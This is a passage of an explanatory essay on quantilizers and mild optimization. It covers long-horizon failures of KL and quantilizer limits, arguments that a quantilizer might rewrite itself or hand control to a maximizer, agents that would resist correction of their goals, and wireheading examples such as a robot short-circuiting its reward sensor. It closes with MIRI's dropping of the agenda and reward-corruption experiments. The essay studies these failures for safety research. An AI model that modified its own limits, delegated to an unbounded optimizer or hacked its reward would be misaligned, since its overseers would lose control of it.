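Even a limit on a system's whole run can fail if the base distribution continues whatever the system has started. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* demonstrates this with a language model that plays a teacher and earns reward when a simulated student's replies sound positive. The base policy is the original language model. The experiment sets a fixed limit on the teacher's total KL divergence from that policy over the conversation, so the teacher can depart from it a lot at one point if it stays close elsewhere.

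The teacher learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which made silence a safe way to collect reward. The teacher used much of its divergence budget early on to establish the silence. Continuing it then required almost no further divergence, because a language model given a transcript full of empty replies predicts more of them. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without changing the total budget, the average divergence per word fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with the smaller budget and rose with the larger one.

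A joint quantilizer could fail in the same way. If its base distribution gives a long run of bad behaviour a probability of 1/10,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/10,000 may follow that run every time, and the bound doesn't depend on the run's length. A check on each action would detect something unusual only near the start.

The pessimistic imitator, which asks a person whenever its serious hypotheses disagree, would be a safer base. In theory it asks less often over time, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but it may never stop asking. For example, the probability at step *t* could be 1/√*t*, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

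Small risks also accumulate when a single action can cause harm on its own. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise the risk of disaster per decision from one in a million, if people were deciding, to one in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, people would have about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster and the quantilizer would have about a 63% chance, even though the additive bound still holds.

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a risk of this kind, in which an agent breaks a safety rule set many turns earlier even though nobody is trying to mislead it. They measured a violation rate of 11.5% with GPT-5.5. They also proved that a violation is practically certain in the long run unless the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. For example, a risk of at least 1/*t* at step *t* shrinks too slowly, because the sum of the risks grows without limit.

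Shen and colleagues propose reminding the agent of the relevant rules and checking every action before it takes effect. This can prevent an action that breaks a stated rule, but it wouldn't stop Taylor's trader, because each of the million trades is allowed on its own.

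## Would a quantilizer remain a quantilizer?

Taylor's guarantees hold only while the system uses her rule. A capable system might be able to edit its own code or write a program to act in its place, and that program could use a different rule. The worry that a quantilizer wouldn't last can mean that it would actively turn itself into a maximizer, that it would do nothing to remain a quantilizer, or that people would abandon it for something that scores higher. People often conflate these claims, but they rest on different arguments, some better than others.

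### Reflective stability and tiling

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given a choice of how to build a successor or change its own code, it will build only a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. Stability isn't always desirable. For example, a utility function that counts only paperclips is stable, because paperclip maximizers try to build only other paperclip maximizers.

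Reflective consistency is a weaker property. A reflectively consistent agent will approve a successor that makes decisions the same way it does, but it may also approve other kinds.

Researchers say that a way of deciding "tiles" when it repeats from one version of an agent to the next, as tiles repeat across a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define tiling in terms of trust. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier stages trust its later ones, relative to some range of modifications that could remove those properties.

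The definition covers both an agent's future self and any separate agents it builds. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the two cases are not deeply different, because an agent that is part of the world can treat its future self as just another part of the world.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

Stuart Armstrong made an older form of the objection in October 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer with a plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold could carry out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the plan to the maximizer. The second option has at least as high an expected utility, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong set aside cases where other agents punish maximizers. If the plan is complicated and the self-modification is simple,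 becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the threshold.

One commenter objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not.

Another commenter gave an example in which a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer on a game show who needs an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 to get 10, and so would expect 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

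Sally's trouble comes from making her decisions one at a time. If she could choose a complete plan before the toss, she would plan to refuse the first prize and would not need to rewrite anything. But she would then behave like a maximizer anyway, at least in this game.

By this argument, a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer only when it can't otherwise reach its threshold. In other cases its rule merely permits the change, which is still a serious flaw in a safety measure. In Yudkowsky's terms, a satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

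Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that at many steps in a system's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution would be just as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficing rule permits either. If the system repeatedly took the highest-ranked solution, it could end up doing a good deal of maximizing without completely rewriting itself or building anything that its designers would recognize as a new agent.

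### The argument applied to quantilizers

The corresponding argument against quantilizers has four premises:

1. The agent can change itself or build other agents.
2. It ranks these options as it ranks any others, by expected proxy utility.
3. A maximizer with the same proxy utility scores at or near the top of this ranking.
4. Nothing in the rule gives any value to remaining a quantilizer.

All four premises are plausible for a capable system, but they don't imply that a quantilizer will replace itself with a maximizer. A quantilizer doesn't simply take its top-ranked option, so the argument also needs a premise about how likely the replacement is under γ.

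Taylor's reply relies on a difference between satisficing and quantilizing. MIRI writes in its summary of her paper that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A satisficer needs only one plan that scores well enough, but a quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ, however high the action scores. If delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under γ, the quantilizer will seldom do it, even when the maximizer would score higher on the quantilizer's own utility function.

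Suppose that a person in the system's position would hand the job to a powerful maximizer once in a million decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer would then do so at most once in 10,000. The cost bound also covers the consequences, provided that the cost of building the maximizer includes all the harm it later causes. If that harm is a billion units, delegation adds 1,000 units to the expected cost of a decision under γ, and at most 100,000 under the quantilizer.

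With a human-like γ, some kinds of self-modification may have zero probability. People can't edit their own source code, so a faithful record of human actions contains no examples of it. But a system that works through a computer could modify itself by typing. Engineers routinely change numbers in settings files, and one of those numbers might be the system's own *q*.

Arbital credits quantilizers with some progress toward stable mildness for a related reason. It describes a version that works with outcomes instead of actions, comparing possible futures with what would happen if the system did nothing and aiming for a random outcome in, say, the top 1%. This version therefore avoids narrowing the future too far, even toward outcomes with very high utility. Building a powerful optimizer would narrow the future greatly, so the quantilizer has a reason to avoid it, however ordinary building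 it might look. Taylor's action-based rule limits only how often the system would build one.

The outcome version also has a drawback. According to Arbital, if a good long-run future is very improbable when the system does nothing, the quantilizer would be expected to choose policies that fall short of that future. A system with this rule might refuse to cure a disease for much the same reason that it refuses to build a maximizer.

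### When building agents is ordinary

Taylor's reply depends on the claim that delegation is rare under γ. This is safe to assume for a robot that imitates people using a joystick to make coffee, since nobody writes a planning program by moving a robot's arm. But it is a poor assumption for a system that imitates programmers, because a programmer asked to shorten a company's delivery times might well write an optimizer, or start one that somebody else wrote, and leave it running.

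If delegation scores higher than everything else, the quantilizer gives it the largest probability that the cap allows:

| Chance of delegating under γ | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| 3 in 100 | 3 in 10 | Certain | Certain |

Programmers start optimizers all the time, and the results are usually fine. If this means that the practice has a low expected cost under γ, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times as high. But the programmers' good record comes mostly from programs that were too weak to do much damage. Among the programs that people might start, the quantilizer favours those with the highest expected scores, which will tend to be the most powerful. The cost of pressing a button to start the best available program can also rise as programs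 become more dangerous, even though pressing it takes no more skill, so old records may badly understate that cost.

The reply also weakens when the choice recurs. Suppose a 0.01-quantilizer makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with the one-in-10,000 chance of delegating. On average it will hand over control after ten days, whereas the people it imitates would take nearly three years at the same pace. The system can choose better after most mistakes, but it may not be able to after this one, because the maximizer would then make the decisions and the quantilizer's limits would no longer apply.

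Choosing a complete policy once avoids some of the compounding in repeated decisions, but it doesn't help here. If people delegate in one of every million decisions, they have about a 1% chance of delegating at least once over 10,000 decisions. If the policies that include delegation score highest, they fill almost the entire top 1%, so a joint 0.01-quantilizer would almost certainly draw one of them.

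Designers could remove agent-building from γ, since a quantilizer never takes an action that γ gives zero probability. That works if they can recognize agent-building in all its forms and the job doesn't require any. Removing it would heavily restrict a system whose job is to write software.

### No special reason to tile

Demski and Garrabrant write that quantilization "doesn't seem likely to *tile*", because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. This objection is weaker than the claim that a quantilizer would seek to become a maximizer.

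An invented case makes this concrete. A quantilizer has to choose its own replacement, and γ describes what a team of engineers would install in its place:

| Replacement | Expected proxy score | Chance under γ | Chance if *q* = 0.1 | Chance if *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Quantilizer with a smaller *q* | 80 | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Quantilizer with the same *q* | 70 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
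| Plain imitator | 50 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The engineers would keep the existing design 85% of the time, but the 0.1-quantilizer keeps it only half the time. When it does, it is because the engineers like the design, not because the system values it. If each upgrade had these odds, the original design would have about a 3% chance of surviving five upgrades. The changes also all lead toward stronger optimization, because the quantilizer discards the imitator, the only option milder than itself, and a maximizer is unlikely to turn itself back into a quantilizer.

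This drift is compatible with Taylor's reply. If the engineers would install a maximizer only once in a million upgrades, the quantilizer will rarely install one either. But its stability then depends on the engineers, and the designers need to know a good deal about how those engineers would behave in a situation that may never have come up.

Other kinds of agents also fail to tile. Demski and Garrabrant report that the tiling results available in 2019 covered only limited procedures, such as satisficers aiming for a threshold. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning, it runs into a logical inconsistency. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it can put off a task forever because it always expects to do it later.

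Demski and colleagues have since sketched results for expected utility maximizers that reason with probabilities. In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses a single policy covering every situation it might face. For any policy that includes self-modification, they construct another that looks the same from outside but does not change the agent's code. For example, instead of altering its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot pretends to do so, then acts as the altered robot would have. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

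They don't find this very satisfying, because the agent chooses everything in advance in a single calculation and so never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. Even so, nobody seems to have proved a similar theorem for quantilizers. A quantilizer over policies would have no reason to prefer or avoid soldering. It would rank the robot's two policies equally, and γ would determine the choice between them.

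### What a maximizer preserves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) helps to show what is missing by modelling maximizers that can make any change to themselves at any time. In its example, a chess-playing system discovers a bug in its text interface. The system can replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value by submitting a certain command instead of a move.

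Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. It makes the change, because every future will then look perfect.
- An "ignorant" agent judges by its current utility function but doesn't take into account that a modification will alter its later choices. It is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident.
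- A "realistic" agent judges by its current utility function and does foresee how a modification will change its behaviour. It leaves the bug alone, because its altered self would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts on the path it actually follows will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The agent can still change itself in other ways, such as rewriting itself to run faster. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) cautions that the incentive to preserve the original utility function isn't an absolute guarantee, and describes simulations in which an agent fails to preserve its reward function.

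The theorem doesn't apply to quantilizers because it assumes a policy that is optimal by the agent's utility function, and a quantilizer's policy is deliberately suboptimal. A realistic maximizer protects its performance on its utility function, and quantilization gives up some of that performance for safety.

In the same paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring, which is closer to the quantilizer's situation. Designers often make learning agents explore, for example by taking a random action now and then, so that they don't get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. Exploration typically lowers expected utility, which gives the agent a reason to stop. A quantilizer's random draw also lowers expected utility as measured by the proxy, so a realistic maximizer with access to the code would have the same reason to remove the draw.

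If one part of a system quantilizes everyday actions while another installs whichever upgrade scores highest, the system would lose its mildness at the first opportunity, and the argument for active rewriting succeeds. But a system that also quantilizes its choices about its own code is not a maximizer with a random step added at the end. For that system, the arguments support only the weaker claim that it would fail to preserve itself, unless γ makes delegation common or *q* is extremely small.

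### Making mildness stable

Designers could penalize self-modification in the utility function so that such options rank too low for the quantilizer to select. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar penalty for their agents, but observed that some modifications are beneficial, such as those that save computing time without changing behaviour, and that it may be hard to permit only these. A quantilizer's designers would also have to penalize less direct routes, such as building a separate agent or persuading an operator to lower *q*, which would again require them to list everything that could go wrong.

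Arbital says reflective stability appears to be the key subproblem of mild optimization. An agent could follow a low-effort plan of building another agent that optimizes hard. To rule this out, Arbital would count the new agent's optimization against the plan, along with that of any optimizer that arises as a side effect. Building an equally mild agent could still be acceptable.

To enforce this, the system would need to measure optimization in anything it might create, and the 2016 agenda had already identified the lack of such a measure as an obstacle. Arbital connects the task to the "Other-izer Problem", the search for a decision rule that is reflectively stable and that an agent with limited computing power could follow. Ideally the rule would also have a mildness setting that the agent preserves. Arbital predicted that progress would come mainly from theory that ignores limits on computing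 power, because the failures seemed hard to reproduce in the machine learning systems of the time.

Stability would also have a drawback, because an agent determined to remain a quantilizer might resist designers who tried to correct a bad choice of γ. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will similarly resist its designers' attempts to change that function. An ordinary quantilizer places no value on its own rule, so it at least has no special reason to defend the rule against correction.

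### Whether people would keep it

Even if a quantilizer preserved its rule perfectly, its owners could still replace it. Taylor and colleagues, drawing on Paul Christiano, warn that if alignment techniques don't scale with intelligence, large gaps will open between what machine learning systems can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently. Quantilizers have such a gap by design. In the fundraising example, a maximizer that sells families' data raises nearly six times as much as a 0.2-quantilizer.

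This claim is about people and institutions, and the arguments about tiling aren't relevant to it. How strong the pressure is depends partly on who suffers the harm that the proxy leaves out. A school that sells families' data may lose those families, which would make the maximizer a bad purchase even for the school. But the trading firm whose system crashes the market keeps its profit while everyone else shares the damage. A competitor that uses a quantilizer will therefore look worse to investors unless someone makes the first firm pay for the damage.

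## Why MIRI stopped working on the agenda

By the summer of 2017, a year after it published the agenda, MIRI had largely stopped working on it. The technical objections to quantilizers don't seem to have been the reason. Taylor and MIRI each explained why the work stopped, and neither explanation mentions quantilizers or mild optimization by name. Their reasons cover all eight problems in the agenda, so judging how far they apply to mild optimization requires some inference.

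### MIRI's grades for its own progress

For several years MIRI's leaders predicted how much progress they would make in each research area, then graded the outcome. A 1 meant "limited" progress, a 3 "modest" and a 5 "sizable". Each grade reflected the most important result in the area, so one large result counted for more than many small ones.

MIRI didn't grade the 2016 agenda separately. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI wrote that the agenda didn't fit neatly into the existing areas, but classified most of the work as error tolerance or value specification. Taylor and colleagues had organized their eight problems around the same two approaches, and mild optimization falls mainly under error tolerance.

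These are the grades, with MIRI's predictions in parentheses. Those for 2017 come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
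| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

Logical uncertainty is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. Naturalized induction is about how to reason about a world that contains the reasoner, and Vingean reflection is about how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. These abstract areas, along with decision theory, scored at least as high as predicted every year. Error tolerance scored 1 in both 2015 and 2016, although MIRI had predicted 3 for both years. On 21 March 2017, Soares recorded his predictions for the rest of that year and expected error tolerance to score 1 again.

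The grades are weaker evidence against the agenda than they look. The 2015 grade covers work done before the agenda existed. Taylor introduced quantilizers that year, so if MIRI counted her theorem under error tolerance, it considered the theorem a limited advance. The 2016 grade covers at most eight months of work on the agenda. Soares based his predictions for 2017 on both how easy he expected progress to be and how many hours researchers would put in, so a prediction of 1 could mean either that the problems looked very hard or that few people planned to work on them.

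### The change of strategy in April 2017

On 30 April 2017, MIRI announced that its senior staff now thought AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had expected. More money and talent were going into AI, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal. MIRI was also struck that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, without what MIRI considered a large conceptual advance. The change in MIRI's view was moderate, and its combined estimate still put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by 2035.

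MIRI planned to spend the year exploring new directions in safety research. It would keep this work private until at least late 2017, because the results might help others build AGI sooner. Privacy would also spare researchers from weighing that risk every time they had an idea. MIRI was also hiring software engineers to implement and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

None of this cancelled the 2016 agenda. MIRI promised to write more about task AI and about ways to limit the scope of an AGI's problem-solving, a subject close to mild optimization. But Taylor, the agenda's leader, was by then working with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on how a general method of prediction could give rise to "misaligned subagents", meaning parts of a system that pursue their own goals. MIRI considered that problem closest to naturalized induction, a topic from its older agenda.

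### Taylor's account

Taylor gave her own account in a forum post, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), where "AAMLS" stands for the agenda's title. She called the post a personal statement and said she wasn't speaking for MIRI or anyone else who had worked on the agenda. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed the post as new on 16 June, so it probably dates from shortly before then.

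Progress had been slow. Jessica Taylor had developed some concrete ideas about inductive ambiguity identification, but in retrospect they looked like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of that. She and some colleagues had also thought about many of the other problems and understood them slightly better, but still too vaguely to make progress towards solutions.

Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult, and she partly blamed how she had selected them. She had included problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable. In practice, "plausibly solvable" meant that an existing approach had a known flaw and she had a vague intuition that it was possible to do better, perhaps because people manage it somehow. Agent foundations researchers had started with a much stronger sense that their problems must have solutions. For instance, before anyone had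 a good theory of logical uncertainty, researchers could already suspect that some method would work in the limit of unlimited time. Taylor had come to think that such strong intuitions were a better guide because, although they can be wrong, they are based on a definite model that research can test.

She also described the agenda as "going for the throat". It tried to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify the right goal, by assuming access to tools such as powerful reinforcement learning. Its problems were therefore more exposed to the difficulties of alignment as a whole than the problems in agent foundations were.

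MIRI stopped working on the agenda partly because Taylor strongly preferred theory to experiment, and the agenda's problems turned out not to suit pure theory. There was no clear mathematical standard for what would count as a solution. Taylor wasn't sure that the problem of giving a system goals about the world had a recognizable mathematical statement at all.

Most strikingly, she wrote that although she was officially the agenda's leader, she had mostly done other things:

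- Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.
- In November and December she tried to work out why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed.
- In early 2017 she turned to the problem of misaligned subagents, and then, until April, to strategy and to how groups of people form beliefs. (She dates this work to 2016, evidently by mistake.)

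Taylor believed these projects were more valuable than working on the agenda would have been. She acknowledged that this had made the official story somewhat misleading.

She had also come to believe that some essential safety problems are philosophically hard, and that attempts to turn current thinking about them into mathematics will fail because the thinking itself is confused. She had become wary of committing to any one agenda, since every agenda she knew of either contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of AI safety. She cared less about whether outsiders could understand the research, which had been a significant point in the 2016 agenda's favour. She still recommended the paper to people new to the field.

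Some of these reasons fit mild optimization better than others. Engineers had a flawed approach to it in early stopping, and people obviously do finish jobs without going to extremes, which is the pattern Taylor had learned to distrust. The agenda's definition also used phrases like "pretty well" and "clever enough", which gave no mathematical standard for a solution, although quantilizers do have an exact definition and proof. Taylor didn't include mild optimization in her examples of philosophically hard problems.

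Taylor's preference for theory may have mattered more. The agenda's most concrete proposal for mild optimization was an experiment with video games, but she mentioned no experiments when she listed the agenda's progress.

### The departures and MIRI's account

MIRI published *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* on 4 July 2017. Later that month, it reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter* that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that four full-time researchers had joined, including Eisenstat and Abram Demski. MIRI wrote that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat" and that this reflected both the arrivals and the departures.

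MIRI wrote in its review of 2017, published in November 2018, that it had reduced its focus on the agenda during 2017. It still considered the problems highly important and regularly returned to them, but had so far found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. The researchers who had been working on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms. MIRI never wrote that it had abandoned the problems, and the 2016 agenda was one of the subjects of its 2017 research workshops.

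MIRI did not stop the work for lack of money. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. It spent slightly less than the $2.1 million to $2.5 million it had planned, and the largest difference from its budget arose because the agenda's researchers left and MIRI paid for less of this work than it had expected.

### Difficulty, staff and strategy

Difficulty is the best-supported explanation, because Taylor and MIRI both gave it and were in a position to know. But the agenda never had a thorough test. MIRI had planned for half its team to work mainly on it for at least a year. By Taylor's dates, she was busy with logical induction about two months after the paper appeared, although she led the agenda. Neither she nor MIRI recorded how much time LaVictoire and Critch put in. A few months of intermittent work by a very small group is enough to show that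 the problems aren't easy to solve, but it is little evidence of what several years of steady work would have achieved. Difficulty and neglect are also hard to separate, since Taylor suspected that she kept finding other things to do partly because the problems were so hard.

The departures probably ended work on the agenda, but the decline had begun earlier. Soares had already predicted limited progress, MIRI had planned its new research, and Taylor had explained why she wasn't working on the agenda. Although MIRI was hiring faster than it was losing people and could in principle have given the problems to somebody else, a research agenda at such a small organization depended on who wanted to work on it. MIRI had only seven technical research staff that autumn, according to its 2016 fundraising post.

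The new research directions competed with the agenda for attention. Soares (2018) wrote that they stemmed from ideas that he, Benya Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had developed, and that Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. That would be around 2015, before the 2016 agenda, so MIRI didn't invent the programme to replace an agenda that had failed. MIRI also had money to spend, and it believed that in the new work it could turn the efforts of good engineers into research progress, whereas previously it had needed a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

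The proposed game experiment on mild optimization needed engineers, but MIRI did not announce the first hires for its new engineering positions until a fundraising post of 1 December 2017, about five months after it reported that Taylor had left.

### Why shorter timelines did not help

In the discussion under the 2016 fundraising post, Taylor explained that the agenda was meant for a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which AGI arrives soon and the technology is not much more principled than the deep learning of the day. A few months later, MIRI decided that this scenario had become more likely. It wrote in its April update that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to share features with existing machine learning systems. By that reasoning, MIRI should have given the agenda more attention, which makes its change of strategy puzzling.

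One answer is that a closer deadline can make a problem more urgent without making it easier. If months of thinking have led nowhere, the deadline can be a reason to switch to something more promising.

More fundamentally, MIRI's leaders doubted whether advanced machine learning systems could be made safe at all. In the 2016 fundraising post, Soares wrote that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms more theoretically principled than machine learning. In 2018 he wrote more bluntly that, even with major progress on making current systems robust, he expected an AGI built on similar principles to be "too opaque to align in practice". One aim of the new research was therefore to find an alternative foundation for optimization to gradient descent, the method of training a model through many small adjustments.

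If Soares was right, the growing chance that AGI would resemble machine learning was a reason to change what developers build. By December 2017, MIRI planned to steer leading developers toward kinds of AI that are easier to understand and align, because it expected that most other kinds could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years.

This makes MIRI's choice consistent but still risky. If AGI is close, which is the case the 2016 agenda was meant to hedge against, developers have little time to adopt an entirely new foundation, and they may not want to. Soares made a related point when he discussed whether MIRI should publish its results. He wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want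 to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

MIRI remained interested in limited AI. Its December 2017 plan relied on a task AI that would automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the period of greatest danger. MIRI thought developers were much more likely to succeed if they gave this system only the capabilities it needed. The plan therefore still needed a solution to mild optimization, or something equivalent.

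### Where the problems went

In 2017 Garrabrant reorganized the agent foundations agenda into four categories, which he and Demski later presented as parts of a larger problem called embedded agency. One category, robust delegation, is the problem of building highly capable agents that people can trust to carry out a task for them. In its December 2017 post, MIRI placed most of the 2016 agenda in this category. It also kept a category called "other" in its plans for 2018, partly for any progress on the agenda's problems that had more to do with machine learning than with agent foundations.

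MIRI's scheme still included mild optimization, and Demski and Garrabrant discussed quantilizers in their survey of embedded agency. But it is much less clear that anyone at MIRI was trying to solve the problem of mild optimization.

MIRI gave the new category, robust delegation, a 4 for 2017, against a prediction of 1, but that grade is very little evidence of progress on making flawed goals safe. Robust delegation combined most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification, and in each year from 2015 to 2017 its grade equals the highest of the three. In 2017 Vingean reflection got a 4, error tolerance a 2 and value specification a 1, so the high grade reflects work such as MIRI's progress on tiling.

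MIRI also warned readers that merging its research categories hid several failed predictions. In 2016 it had expected significant progress on error tolerance and value specification but not on Vingean reflection, and the opposite happened. These errors were in opposite directions, so they nearly cancelled out once the categories were merged.

MIRI raised its grade for error tolerance from 1 to 2 in the year the agenda's researchers left. It didn't say which result led to the higher grade, but its review mentions clearer thinking about Goodhart's law and a paper by Carey on how agents that are uncertain of their goals can still fail to be corrigible. Either could have contributed.

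The reorganization came too late to have caused the decline, although it may have made it seem unnecessary to end the agenda formally. One central question of mild optimization also appeared in the research that replaced the agenda. When Soares invited engineers to join MIRI in 2018, one of the questions he said they might help answer was whether there is a "loophole-free way to upper-bound the amount of optimization" inside an optimizer. This is very close to the measure that Taylor and colleagues had said was missing two years earlier. By then MIRI kept most of its results private by default, so outsiders were unlikely to learn how much progress anyone made on the question.

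### How quietly the agenda ended

MIRI dropped the agenda somewhat quietly. In February 2017 it published *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of Taylor's talk, which describes the agenda's problems as ones that MIRI was working on, although by her own account Taylor had been mostly occupied with other things for months. The June newsletter linked to her explanation under the label "Jessica Taylor on the AAMLS Agenda", which did not indicate that she had stopped. The July newsletter reported the departures without naming the agenda. MIRI assessed the work in two sentences of a review published almost eleven months after the year it covered, and apologized for the delay.

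Still, "quietly" is an overstatement, because Taylor's explanation was public, detailed and unusually frank. MIRI pointed its newsletter's readers to it before reporting that she had left. The Future of Life Institute posted a copy of the July 2017 newsletter on its website the next day, which spread the news of the departures further. Anyone who followed MIRI closely could have known by mid-June 2017 that the agenda's leader wasn't working on it, and why.

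At the end of 2020, MIRI scaled back the research that had replaced the agenda, and reported Soares's verdict that this research had "largely failed". In January 2024, MIRI made policy and communications its main focus. It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. MIRI also closed its agent foundations team that year, according to Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024).

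## Tests in reinforcement learning and use with language models

Researchers outside MIRI tested quantilizers on small simulated tasks in 2017 and 2019, while MIRI was moving on to other work. Quantilizers clearly beat maximizers in these tests but seldom beat plain imitation. Developers of language models adopted best-of-n sampling because it was simple and effective. The method also satisfies the quantilizer's cost bound, so research on it provides much of the evidence about mild optimization in current systems.

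### Agents with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper from the Australian National University and DeepMind, studies agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from the reward alone that the sensor has malfunctioned.

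The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the truth. If the observed reward can be wrong anywhere and in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A better guarantee therefore requires some assumption about the errors.

The researchers assumed that at most a fraction *f* of the states are corrupt, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assumed that good states are plentiful, meaning that with rewards between 0 and 1, at most a tenth of the states have a true reward below 0.1, at most half have one below 0.5, and so on. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

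At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass this threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *f*/(1 − δ). Any other pick brings a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − *f*/(1 − δ))

The guarantee is largest when δ = 1 − √*f*, where it equals (1 − √*f*)². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt (*f* = 0.001), the guarantee is about 0.94 out of 1. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can end up with almost nothing.

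Simpler ways of adding randomness don't achieve this. Suppose one of an agent's 100 actions leads to a good state and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states, not among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of settling in the good one.

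The researchers also ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and mostly takes the best one, and with a "softmax" version that chooses more randomly. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps:

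| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because it could settle on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

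All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the others, so a random pick from the admitted tiles should earn about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile, the agents with the two higher thresholds did far worse, and the definition does not explain why.

The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, because the theorem requires good states to be plentiful and most of the tiles are poor. If it did apply, δ = 0.8 would guarantee 0.64, which the agents reached only when the grid had four goal tiles.

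In most realistic tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Picking at random among high-scoring policies doesn't solve this, since many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The researchers defined a more general agent that picks among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. They called it impractical because it has to evaluate every policy that depends only on the current state.

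### Quantilizing human demonstrations

Carey's 2019 experiments are closer to Taylor's original idea, because the base distribution comes from people. He took three standard simulated tasks and gave the agents a flawed proxy for each:

| Task | Proxy reward | True performance | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
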